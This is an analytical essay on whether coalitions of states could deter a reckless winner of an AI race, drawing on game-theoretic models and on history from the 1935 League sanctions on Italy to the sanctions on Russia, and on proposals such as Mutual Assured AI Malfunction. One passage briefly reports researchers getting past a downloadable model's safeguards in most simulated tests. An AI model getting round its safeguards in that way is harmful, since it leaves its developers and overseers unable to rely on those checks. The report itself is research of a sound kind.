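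Researchers disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states are the most tempted to race, since a little corner-cutting could decide the result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. An article in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, argues that a close race makes a truce more sensible, because both powers could then get the technology at about the same time and keep the present balance. Both claims can be true, because evenly matched states gain more from a truce but each also gains more by breaking it. Outside penalties for a breach would therefore be most useful when the race is close.

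Inspections could make the race more dangerous if they revealed too much. In the two-team case above, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds when the teams know how capable they both are. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a developer had met the standard. But secrecy can be dangerous too. The working paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a state overestimating its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The best reports might therefore correct exaggerated fears without revealing to a state exactly how far behind it is.

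Safety research can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. In the worked example, suppose a state is holding back because of the threat, and researchers then halve the danger of racing to 5%. Racing is then worth about 43.5 even under the threat, so the state races, and the risk of catastrophe from its racing rises from zero to 5%. Further improvements would eventually make everyone safer, but the coalition might have to strengthen its threat in the meantime.

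### Fear, overconfidence and disbelief

A government acts on what it believes, so mistaken beliefs can make the threat fail as easily as a weak coalition can. The table shows the worked example with one number changed at a time, and then with all three changed together.

| What the racer believes | Value of racing without the threat | Expected penalty needed ($cw$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44 | 0.07 |
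| The rival will keep racing ($R$ = 20) | 44 | 0.44 |
| It will almost certainly win ($p$ = 0.9) | 71 | 0.38 |
| There is almost no danger ($d$ = 0.01) | 58.4 | 0.31 |
| All three | 88.1 | 0.76 |

Fear of losing raises the threshold most, and it can make a racer impossible to deter by threatening denial. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves, whether or not China keeps control. They race because 10% is less than 20%. The spoils play no part in the decision, so withholding them would make no difference. In the inequality, racing is worth at least $-dD$ even if other states withhold everything, so denial cannot stop a state for which holding back is worth less than that.

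Katzke and Futerman conclude that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They are right about commitments to withhold trade or recognition. A coalition facing such a state would have to reduce the 20%, either by restraining China at the same time or by convincing American leaders that the coalition would protect them if China won.

Tan (2025) extends this reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If a rival will race anyway and its failure would ruin everyone, a state that holds back is exposed to the same catastrophe. The loss is then the same whether or not the state races, so a worse catastrophe does not discourage racing. Denial would still count against racing, because only the winner suffers it. But if losing is worth nothing and the danger is the same either way, racing remains the better choice unless other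 states withhold the entire prize.

Tan proposes two remedies that would work together. The first makes developers liable for unsafe deployment, at up to twice the shared loss in a two-player race. The second makes the winner share its prize, so that coming second is less bad. Liability can take more from the winner than the prize is worth, which denial cannot do, but someone has to be able to collect it.

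Tan's model describes a race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which states can still choose whether to start racing. In the RAND model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. If both models are right, a coalition should make its threat early, while each government still believes its rival might hold back.

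Overconfidence raises both the loss a state expects from denial and the value it sees in racing. If a state puts its chance of winning at 90% instead of 60%, its expected loss from denial rises from 8 points to about 12, but the value of racing rises by 27 points, so it races anyway. Both rivals could make this mistake, although their true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They worry that two countries could go to war because each expected to win. The same error could keep both in a race.

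Disbelief in the danger works differently, because it makes the threat look unnecessary as well as too small. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% will not stop for an expected penalty below 31% of the prize, so a coalition able to withhold 30% would fail even if it were certain to act. Convincing that government of the danger would do more than strengthening the embargo, because if it put the chance at 10%, the threshold would fall to 7%.

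Roussel and colleagues think that beliefs are moving in this direction. They cite surveys of the American public, warnings from leading researchers, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This is better evidence about the public and researchers than about the few officials who would decide whether to race. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that election cycles may lead those officials to make short-term choices that harm their country.

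A serious accident might convince them more quickly. In Tan's model, though, it would not slow the race, because a state that stopped would still be exposed to its rival's mistakes. The effect of an accident would therefore depend on whether frightened governments thought holding back would make them safer. If each expected the other to carry on, both could keep racing even though they were more afraid.

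## Why states would carry out the threat or drop it

If governments threaten to punish a reckless winner, a racer has to guess how they will behave after it has won. They may sincerely mean the threat when they announce it and still have good reasons not to carry it out a few years later.

### Once the race is over

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People expect it to protect the houses once families live in them, so they build anyway, and the government then pays for the defences.

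A threat of denial has the same weakness, since boycotting the winner cannot undo a skipped inspection. States would still have reason to carry out the threat, because punishing this winner may deter the next offender and may push the winner to accept inspections of whatever it builds next.

Deterring future offenders is a strong reason to punish conquest, since another state could invade a neighbor next year. It is a weaker reason to punish the winner of a race to superintelligence, because a winner with a decisive advantage might leave nobody to deter. States would therefore do better to promise that the penalties will end when the winner admits inspectors. They would then have a reason to enforce the penalties after the race, because getting inspectors in would still matter.

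Even governments that wanted to punish the winner might each leave the work to the others. Suppose that keeping the rule alive is worth 6 to each coalition member, and that the rule survives only if most members enforce it. Enforcing it costs a member 3 in lost trade. A member that deals with the winner while most others refuse gets an extra 2, because the winner will offer good terms to anyone who breaks ranks. (The numbers are invented.)

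| This member's choice | Most others enforce | Most others deal with the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | 3 | −3 |
| Deal with the winner | 8 | 0 |

Dealing with the winner gives this member 5 more points in the first column and 3 more in the second. The collective action problem is that if every member deals for this reason, they all get 0 when they could all have had 3.

Better coordination would not solve the timing problem. If nobody expects another race, the rule might be worth only 2 to each member. Full enforcement would then leave each of them with −1, so they would prefer to drop the threat even if they could all trust one another.

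Members also watch what the coalition's largest power does. In 2025 the United States planned to relax its limits on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China as part of a trade agreement. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to Derisk From China* (2025) reported industry doubts that Washington could persuade its allies to restrict their own sales the next time it asked.

### The sanctions on Italy

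Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and four days later the Council of the League of Nations found that it had gone to war in breach of the League Covenant. This was much faster than the League's inquiry into Manchuria. Only Italy, Austria and Hungary dissented in the Assembly. Albania said that it remained faithful to the Covenant but could not join the sanctions, because Italy was its ally and main economic partner. The sanctions took effect on 18 November.

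Most League members took part. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, includes a count of the replies governments had sent to the League by the end of January.

| Measure | Governments that accepted it | Governments that reported it in force |
|---|---|---|
| No arms for Italy | 52 | 50 |
| No loans or credit | 52 | 48 |
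| No imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| No exports to Italy of listed goods | 51 | 47 |
| Help for members that lost trade | 46 | not counted |

The goods that League members withheld from Italy included rubber, tin, aluminium, mules and camels, but not oil, coal, steel or pig iron. Members had chosen goods that they mainly supplied themselves. Italy could buy the others elsewhere, above all from the United States, which had never joined the League. The embargo therefore left out much of what the Italian army needed.

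In November the League's sanctions committee agreed in principle to add oil, coal, iron and steel once a ban could be effective. The following February, experts estimated that Italy had enough oil for two and a half to three months. They expected a worldwide embargo to become fully effective after about three to three and a half months, but thought an embargo by League members alone would only make oil harder to get and more expensive. The United States had supplied less than 7% of Italy's oil in the early 1930s, but it could easily have supplied all of it. The experts thought an embargo would work if American companies did not raise their sales above the old level.

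American oil shipments to Italy instead rose fivefold, according to Strang's *Collective failure* (2024). President Roosevelt had no legal power to stop them, and the Senate would not give it to him. Sellers also had a growing incentive to ignore a ban. Oil prices in Italy rose by about 41% between June and November 1935, according to figures in Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, partly because buyers expected an embargo that never came.

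Historians still argue about whether an oil embargo would have stopped Italy's war in Ethiopia. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that it would have forced him to withdraw within a week, but that is hard to reconcile with the experts' estimate of his stocks. Ristuccia calculates that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal, and that the success of a crude oil embargo would have depended on the United States. An embargo that also covered fuel oil would have had a better chance, even with limited American help.

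Britain and France had reasons besides American oil for not wanting to test an oil embargo. France wanted to keep its informal alliance with Italy against Germany, and Britain feared that Italy would attack British forces. When the British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an embargo in March 1936, opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Both governments could cite the experts' report to justify not trying one.

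The measures the League did adopt worked slowly. Strang estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa after seven months of war, and on 4 July 1936 the League decided to end the sanctions.

Recognition followed within months. A minister later gave the UK Parliament a list of League members that had in some form done something equivalent to recognising the conquest. The list begins with Hungary and Albania in November 1936 and puts Britain and France in December. In April 1938 the British government, which had pressed hardest for sanctions, hoped to draw Italy away from Germany and promised Rome to help remove the obstacles that kept other League members from recognising Italian rule. The next month its new Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, told the League that only war could drive Italy out,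 according to the newspaper report *Ethiopian Conquest*.

### How trade found its way to Russia

The League worried that Italian goods would get around the import ban by passing through other countries. It treated a product as Italian unless at least 25% of its value came from work done elsewhere, and its experts soon wanted to raise the figure to about 50%. Canada let its customs officers demand certificates of origin for goods from Germany, Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Albania, which had not joined the ban and could have passed Italian products off as their own.

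Sanctions on Russia since 2022 have had the same problem on a larger scale. The EU's exports to Russia fell from about €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023. Over the same two years, its exports to Kyrgyzstan, a country of about seven million people, rose from under €300 million to more than €2.5 billion. Exports to Armenia and Kazakhstan also jumped, and traders sent much of the extra cargo on to Russia.

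The extra exports to Kyrgyzstan equal less than a twentieth of the trade that the EU lost with Russia, so most European goods did not reach Russia by another route. But smugglers concentrated on the goods that Russia needed most. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", such as chips and navigation equipment, only 10% less than before the sanctions.

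Most countries had never agreed to the sanctions on Russia, so much of the trade that replaced its trade with Europe was legal in the countries where it took place. Trade between China and Russia grew from $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023. Russia's share of India's oil imports rose from about 2% to more than a third, and Indian refiners got a discount. The sanctions still hurt Russia. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers but only 9% for other buyers.

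A reckless AI winner would find it easier to evade restrictions on selling services, because it could sell them over the internet through a company in a neutral country, with no goods passing through customs. Restrictions on buying advanced chip-making machines would be harder to evade. The winner could not buy one from a middleman in Bishkek, because ASML knows where each of its machines is and sends engineers to keep it running.

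### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), in which Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues at the Peterson Institute studied 204 episodes since the First World War. They judged about 34% at least partly successful. The rate was about 51% when the sanctions sought a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, but 21% when they were meant to stop a military adventure. Robert Pape objected in 1997 that an earlier edition had counted too many successes. He accepted only five of the 40 it listed and argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

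Both counts leave out governments that gave way before anyone imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that threats of sanctions worked more often than sanctions themselves, which fits what Nicholas Miller found about nuclear programmes. A coalition threatening denial would at first demand something modest, such as letting inspectors in. Once the racer had won, the coalition would be demanding that it give up much of its prize, and sanctions have a poor record of winning concessions that large.

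Drezner also argues that governments are quickest to sanction their adversaries, even though sanctions work better against allies. An adversary expects more disputes and won't give way now for fear of looking weak in the next one, whereas an ally has less to fear from a concession and usually more trade to lose. If he is right, Washington's allies would have a better chance than China of influencing a reckless American winner, but would be much less eager to try.

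### When the winner is an ally or has a veto

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions on itself, because the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

States can still act without the Security Council. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt after it had nationalised the Suez Canal, and vetoed the Council's attempts to respond. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire, but American financial pressure had more effect. The pound was under heavy strain, and the United States refused to support it or let Britain draw on the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to leave. British and French troops had left by Christmas.

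So a permanent member of the Security Council can be forced to give up its spoils, even by its own ally. But Britain depended on a richer and stronger state that disapproved of its actions, and the United States depends on no such state today.

Europe's treatment of Israel is a more recent test of how governments act against a partner. By September 2025 the Netherlands, Norway, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had sanctioned the Israeli ministers Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025). The European Commission proposed that the whole EU do the same and end some of Israel's tariff-free access to its market. The sanctions needed every member's consent and the trade measure needed a large majority, and neither had passed by the end of the year. The EU could even consider restricting trade partly because Israel needs European trade far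 more than Europe needs Israel's. If the winner were American or Chinese, Europe would probably be the more dependent side.

### Five ways to hold a coalition together

A law that imposes penalties automatically is the most direct answer to the timing problem, because governments then have to act to lift the penalties rather than to impose them. But legislators can weaken or repeal such a law. Congress began loosening the sanctions on India and Pakistan after two months. Officials can also avoid triggering the penalties by declining to rule on whether the law's conditions have been met. American law requires the government to cut off most aid after a military coup against an elected government. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration decided that the law did not oblige it to say whether this had been a coup, so the automatic cut-off never applied.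 A law against reckless AI developers would need to leave that decision to a panel outside the government, and it would be harder to undo if repeal required more than a simple majority.

Another remedy is to start the measures only when enough states have joined, so that the first members don't bear the burden alone. This can also change the choice in the table. If the coalition has exactly the minimum number of members and the measures lapse when one leaves, a member that deals with the winner gets 0 instead of 3, so it stays in. If the coalition has more members than it needs, each can again hope that the others will carry on without it. But at the minimum, the winner has to buy off only one government to end the measures.

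The choice of threshold also matters, because some thresholds let a single country block the threat. The League's conditional oil embargo, which depended on one non-member, never started. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and three decades later it is still not in force because some of them have refused. A threshold based on a share of the world economy would give no single country a veto, unless the share were too high for the coalition to reach without the United States or China.

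Penalizing states that deal with the winner would make breaking ranks less attractive. In the table, a penalty of more than 5 would be enough to deter it. The United States imposes such penalties through secondary sanctions. According to the Atlantic Council, a foreign company that supports a sanctions target can be sanctioned too, and a foreign bank can lose its accounts at American banks. When Washington threatened foreign banks over Russia's military trade in December 2023, many Chinese and Turkish banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* reported that many analysts expected similar measures against Iran's trading partners, including China, Turkey and India.

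These penalties work because most international trade uses dollars. If the United States were the reckless winner, the coalition would lose the state best able to impose them, and that state could use them against the coalition. Other governments would need a blunter tool, such as the export quotas that the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions' *Action Plan 4.0* proposes for countries likely to pass goods on to Russia. Quotas don't require tracing individual shipments, but they also restrict honest buyers in those countries, whose governments may resent the quotas enough to side with the target.

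The fourth remedy, shared compensation, was part of the League's plan for sanctions against Italy. Members promised to buy more from countries that had lost Italian customers. South Africa offered to withhold new trade preferences from League members that stayed out of the sanctions. But fewer governments accepted this measure than any other. Yugoslavia had sold a large part of its exports to Italy and got too little help to replace that trade. Germany took over much of the trade, which made Yugoslavia dependent on a government with worse intentions. In November 1937 Yugoslavia appeared on the British list of states that had in effect recognised the conquest.

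After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, 21 countries asked the Security Council for help with losses from the embargo. Rich governments raised billions of dollars for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, which were essential to the campaign, while most of the others got little. Even full compensation for losses may not be enough to keep a member enforcing. In the table, repaying a member's full loss of 3 raises the value of enforcing from 3 to 6, which is still less than the 8 it would get by dealing with the winner. The coalition would also have to compensate the member for the gains it gave up by refusing the winner's offer, and a winner with superintelligence could keep raising that offer.

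Public pledges give the leaders who make them a reason to follow through. In a 1997 article, James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat believable. A government can sink costs, by spending money now that it will not get back, or tie its hands, by doing something that will hurt it if it backs down later. Building a factory to replace the winner's products would sink costs. A prime minister who promises voters never to license a reckless developer's AI has tied her hands, since they may vote her out if she breaks the promise. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they suffer only if they back down, whereas sunk costs are gone even if the threat succeeds. But a leader with tied hands may enter a conflict she would rather have avoided.

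Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for this mechanism in past crises and reported in 2011 that it rarely mattered. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier promise.

British politics in 1935 offers some support for both views. Strang thinks the government imposed sanctions on Italy because it feared losing the November election otherwise. Weeks after the government won, the Foreign Secretary, Samuel Hoare, agreed with France on a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia. Newspapers revealed the plan, the public was furious, and Hoare resigned. So voters did punish a surrender when they could see it. But they did not get oil added to the embargo, a less visible failure and probably a more important one. A pledge about AI might also fail to tie a government's hands, because that depends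 on an audience that wants the promise kept. If keeping it meant refusing a cancer drug, voters might punish the government for doing so.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) suggests how to combine these remedies. She found that governments cooperate more on sanctions when the government leading them makes visible sacrifices and works through an international institution. During the Falklands War, for example, Britain kept its European partners' support for sanctions on Argentina partly by making concessions in a dispute over the European Community's budget. By this reasoning, states that propose to threaten denial should give something up first, perhaps by excluding uninspected AI systems from their own public services before asking poorer countries to do the same.

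### Coalitions of middle powers

The United States and China are the most likely winners, so several recent proposals rely on the countries just below them in power. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, includes several of the remedies above. The agreement it proposes would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a non-member crossed published red lines, all members would respond together, first with stricter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among the members.

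The plan would add these penalties to an inspection system such as the one Scher and colleagues have drafted. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it is not strictly a threat of denial, though a coalition could use the same penalties against recklessness. In extreme cases it would also let members claim a right of self-defence against dangerous AI research, which goes well beyond denying anyone the spoils.

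The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, extends the sabotage-based deterrence of *Superintelligence Strategy* to many countries. A new organisation would control most of the computing power used for advanced AI, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut down a dangerous project remotely. This low threshold is a clever answer to the veto, because the accused state's friends could not protect it by refusing to vote. France, Britain and the EU would start the coalition and put pressure on the others, beginning with market restrictions and possibly ending with missile strikes on data centres.

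The two plans differ on how clearly to announce a threat. Conjecture and ControlAI want fixed red lines with fixed penalties, so that everyone knows what will happen. The other strategy uses ambiguous thresholds, so that no government has to escalate merely to protect its credibility. Fixed lines look better for trade measures, because coalition members will want excuses not to act, and an ambiguous threshold lets each of them say that the racer has not crossed it yet. Ambiguity makes more sense for missile strikes, where an automatic response could start a war that nobody intended.

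Timing is a problem for both the 2026 strategy and the 2025 plan. France is unlikely to act before AI does a substantial share of AI research, according to a guess in the 2026 strategy. But according to the 2025 plan, even complete economic isolation may not dissuade superpowers once they believe superintelligence is within reach. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same group, once AI has automated most of that research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The threat may therefore become politically possible at about the time it stops being strong enough to deter a superpower.

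In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the 2025 plan's honesty about what it would take but thinks it would be impossible to persuade governments to join. In his view, the plan gives countries no way out once they have joined, greatly rewards defectors, and asks already overstretched governments to give up their national interests for a global mission. He also expects the United States to retaliate against foreign rules that seriously burden its companies.

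*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion piece to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that stopping superintelligence is in every country's national interest, and that a government that understood the danger would enforce a ban out of fear for its own survival. That fear could hold a coalition together before anyone wins the race. It would help much less afterwards, because a reckless winner whose AI had not killed anyone would seem to have proved the fear wrong, even if the winner had only been lucky.

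For now, many countries prefer to side with one of the leaders in the AI race. Conjecture and ControlAI call this the "Vassal's Wager", a bet that the chosen superpower will win and then respect its ally's sovereignty. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as having given up hopes of technological independence in return for American models and a large role in the US data-centre project Stargate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers pool their resources, but finds them still scattered across national projects. An essay from Forethought advises middle powers to bargain with Washington while it needs their help to beat China. Washington would need that help least after an American victory, which is when states would have to carry out a threat to deny it legitimacy and spoils.

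The EU and India could meet the 20% thresholds and activate the 2025 plan by themselves. The EU produces about 18% of world output at market exchange rates and India between 3% and 4%, and together they have more than a fifth of the world's people. Without India, the population threshold would be much harder to reach. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of world output but have less than 10% of the world's people, so they would need several large developing countries to join them.

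But a coalition can pass both thresholds without controlling what a winner needs. The EU and India would bring a huge market and, through the Netherlands, ASML's machines, but they would lack Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chip-making materials. Those three suppliers could slow a racer badly for several years, until it had built its own supply chain. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. All three also rely on American protection against China or North Korea. They could join a threat against a reckless Chinese winner with American support, but joining one against an American winner would risk that protection, and the rest of the coalition could not offer them anything comparable.

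## What happens if the winner can no longer be coerced

Trade bans, asset freezes and refusals of recognition hurt a winner only while it needs something from other states and cannot stop them from withholding it. A winner with a decisive advantage might need nothing from them and ignore an embargo, or it might disable one coalition member's power grid and wait for the others to give in. A racer that expects such an advantage has little reason to fear a threat of denial, however united the coalition is. That expectation is also a strong motive for cutting corners, so the threat may be weakest against the racers that other states most need to stop.

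### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

The winner of an AI race might become too powerful to coerce if AI can do AI research. Oscar Delaney, writing for the think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could then grow quickly, because each AI would help build a better one. The leader could interfere with its rivals' projects while it built up an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage.

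*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state might escape that threat and gain a "strategic monopoly" by locating every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a defence that stopped missiles after launch.

A winner that was dominant only below the nuclear level might still be able to defeat a boycott. Most members of a coalition would have no nuclear weapons, so the winner might get them to resume trade by threatening to cripple their infrastructure with a cyberweapon.

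A strategic monopoly looks much harder to achieve. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that any state could gain a decisive advantage, because it would first have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. Disabling 95% of them would leave about 30, and disabling 99% would leave about six. Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and doubts that even elaborate schemes to block the launchers would stop them all. Missile defence might stop the few warheads that survived a disabling attack, though, so the two together are more worrying than either alone.

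The winner would also need time to turn AI into military power. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. A superintelligence might design such a fighter in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build the factories, test the aircraft and produce enough of them to matter. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because they need no factory.

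Even a monopoly on a powerful new weapon may not let its owner dictate to others. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States had about 50 bombs, but it responded with an airlift. It did not want another war and could not be sure of winning one quickly with the bombs it had. This is only one case, however, and unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence could help its owner design a better one.

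### How far rivals trail

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading models whose weights anyone can download with the first publicly available closed model to get the same score on a common index. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

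The gap also depends on the skill being measured. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January. In cybersecurity, which matters more for coercion, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in October in *The Epoch Brief*, but warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for slightly older models. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

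None of these figures measures the gap in AI capability between two states. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could make the true American lead longer. Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which could make it shorter.

The effect of a three-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research tenfold, and its rival gets the same speedup 93 days later. In those 93 days, the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in two and a half years. But the rival is still only 93 days behind, so to dominate it, the leader would have to turn that progress into usable power within about three months, unless its lead kept growing.

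The United States also has far more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies, so China could steal or imitate a model and still be much weaker.

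### Three kinds of lead

A winner whose rivals are a few months behind still needs foreign trade, and its customers can soon buy something similar elsewhere. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, from general release and gave it to selected defenders. Within about five months, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download that can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Other states could therefore refuse to buy from a reckless winner without lacking a similar system for long.

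The substitute may be no safer, though. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. A coalition boycotting a reckless winner would have to apply the same standard to the runner-up, because buying from an equally careless company would reward the behaviour it wanted to punish.

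A brief lead also gives the winner a reason to act before the lead disappears, perhaps by sabotaging its rivals or demanding concessions. In those few months, a coalition would do better to protect its own networks than to argue about tariffs.

A winner with a long but incomplete lead is years ahead but still imports some of what it needs and cannot rule out nuclear retaliation. It could probably force most small countries to trade with it. It would have more trouble coercing a coalition that included a nuclear power, as long as that power was willing to treat an attack on a partner as an attack on itself.

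Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get what it wanted, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing very little. A winner whose advantage was only decisive might still prefer a settlement, because a confrontation would use up resources it could spend on growth, interrupt profitable trade and perhaps endanger some of its cities. The coalition would have to keep its demands modest, because a winner might let in inspectors to avoid a confrontation but would be very unlikely to hand over its superintelligence.

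The coalition might also have to hold out only until its members caught up in AI or gained some other strength. If the winner expected that, it would have a reason to settle while its position was strongest.

A winner with full dominance can disarm or disable every opponent with little difficulty or loss to itself, so no penalty that other states impose will change its behaviour. A threat made before it won could still have influenced it, because no racer can be certain of achieving dominance. But even a modest chance of dominance can cancel the threat's effect. In the worked example of the racer's decision, a one-in-five chance that victory would bring dominance is enough if the racer values dominance a quarter more than an ordinary victory. Governments that want to deter a race therefore have good reason to challenge exaggerated claims about what the winner would get.

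### Why a leader would struggle to promise restraint

A state about to gain a decisive advantage has its own reason to reassure others. If its rivals expect it to destroy or subjugate them, they may attack while they still can. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convincingly promise not to destroy or subjugate its rivals, and identify two problems.

The first is the *power shift* problem. A promise has to hold after AI has changed what the leader can gain and what others can do to it. Losing an ally's trade or a good reputation may seem serious today but trivial to a country whose economy has grown a hundredfold. The leader's behavior while it still needs other states is also poor evidence of how it will behave once it doesn't.

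The second problem is *type shift*. In models of promises, a state's intentions are usually fixed, but governments and the people in them change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may come to like the idea of domination once it is within reach. Nobody has held this much power before, so a leader's good record in office is weak evidence of how they would use it.

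Patell and Guest use a game with two states to show how the power shift affects a promise. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rival and nothing from leaving it alone. The leader publicly promises restraint, and would lose 30 in reputation if it broke the promise. It would still come out 70 ahead by breaking it, so the promise doesn't hold. To deter the leader, the reputational loss would have to be at least 100. Now suppose the leader spends 30 in advance to show good faith. It can't recover that money whatever it does later, so it still has just as much to gain from dominating its rival.

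They apply this reasoning to four kinds of cost:

| When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later, if it breaks the promise | Its reputation suffers after a public pledge | Dominance may be worth more than its reputation |
| Now, whatever it does later | It funds research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive leader would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
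| Later, whatever it does | It keeps funding that research | The same |
| Now, with repayment if it keeps the promise | It leaves valuable assets with a third party | The assets may look trivial after the power shift |

The last kind is the most useful to a coalition that wants to threaten denial, because it would give other states something to withhold before the winner became too strong. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as its main victim. A mechanism that automatically shut down important American military systems if the United States attacked first would impose a similar penalty without a host.

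They also describe ways to remove the option of attacking. A country could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or train its AI to refuse to help subjugate another country. But rivals would have to confirm that the restrictions were real and that no unrestricted weapons or AI systems existed elsewhere. AI that helps with ordinary science might also invent something its owner could use for conquest without further help from the AI. And each AI system would have to pass the restriction on to the next one it helped build.

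Laws could help a little, but they would need careful drafting. An American bill from 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about major armed conflicts, defined as operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike could fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the strongest of these measures today. But rivals may not need complete reassurance. Suppose that in their game the rival loses 40 if it attacks the leader and 100 if it is dominated. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would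 then use it to dominate the rival, the chance of domination is 12.5%. A modest promise might keep the rival's estimate below 40%, though not if the rival had become convinced of all three points.

### Threats that act before the win

If states can't punish a dominant winner, they have to stop it from becoming dominant. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrent described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is meant to do this through the threat of sabotage. Rivals would start with covert interference and attack data centres openly only if milder measures failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI superpowers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend.

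Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the ones before it are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
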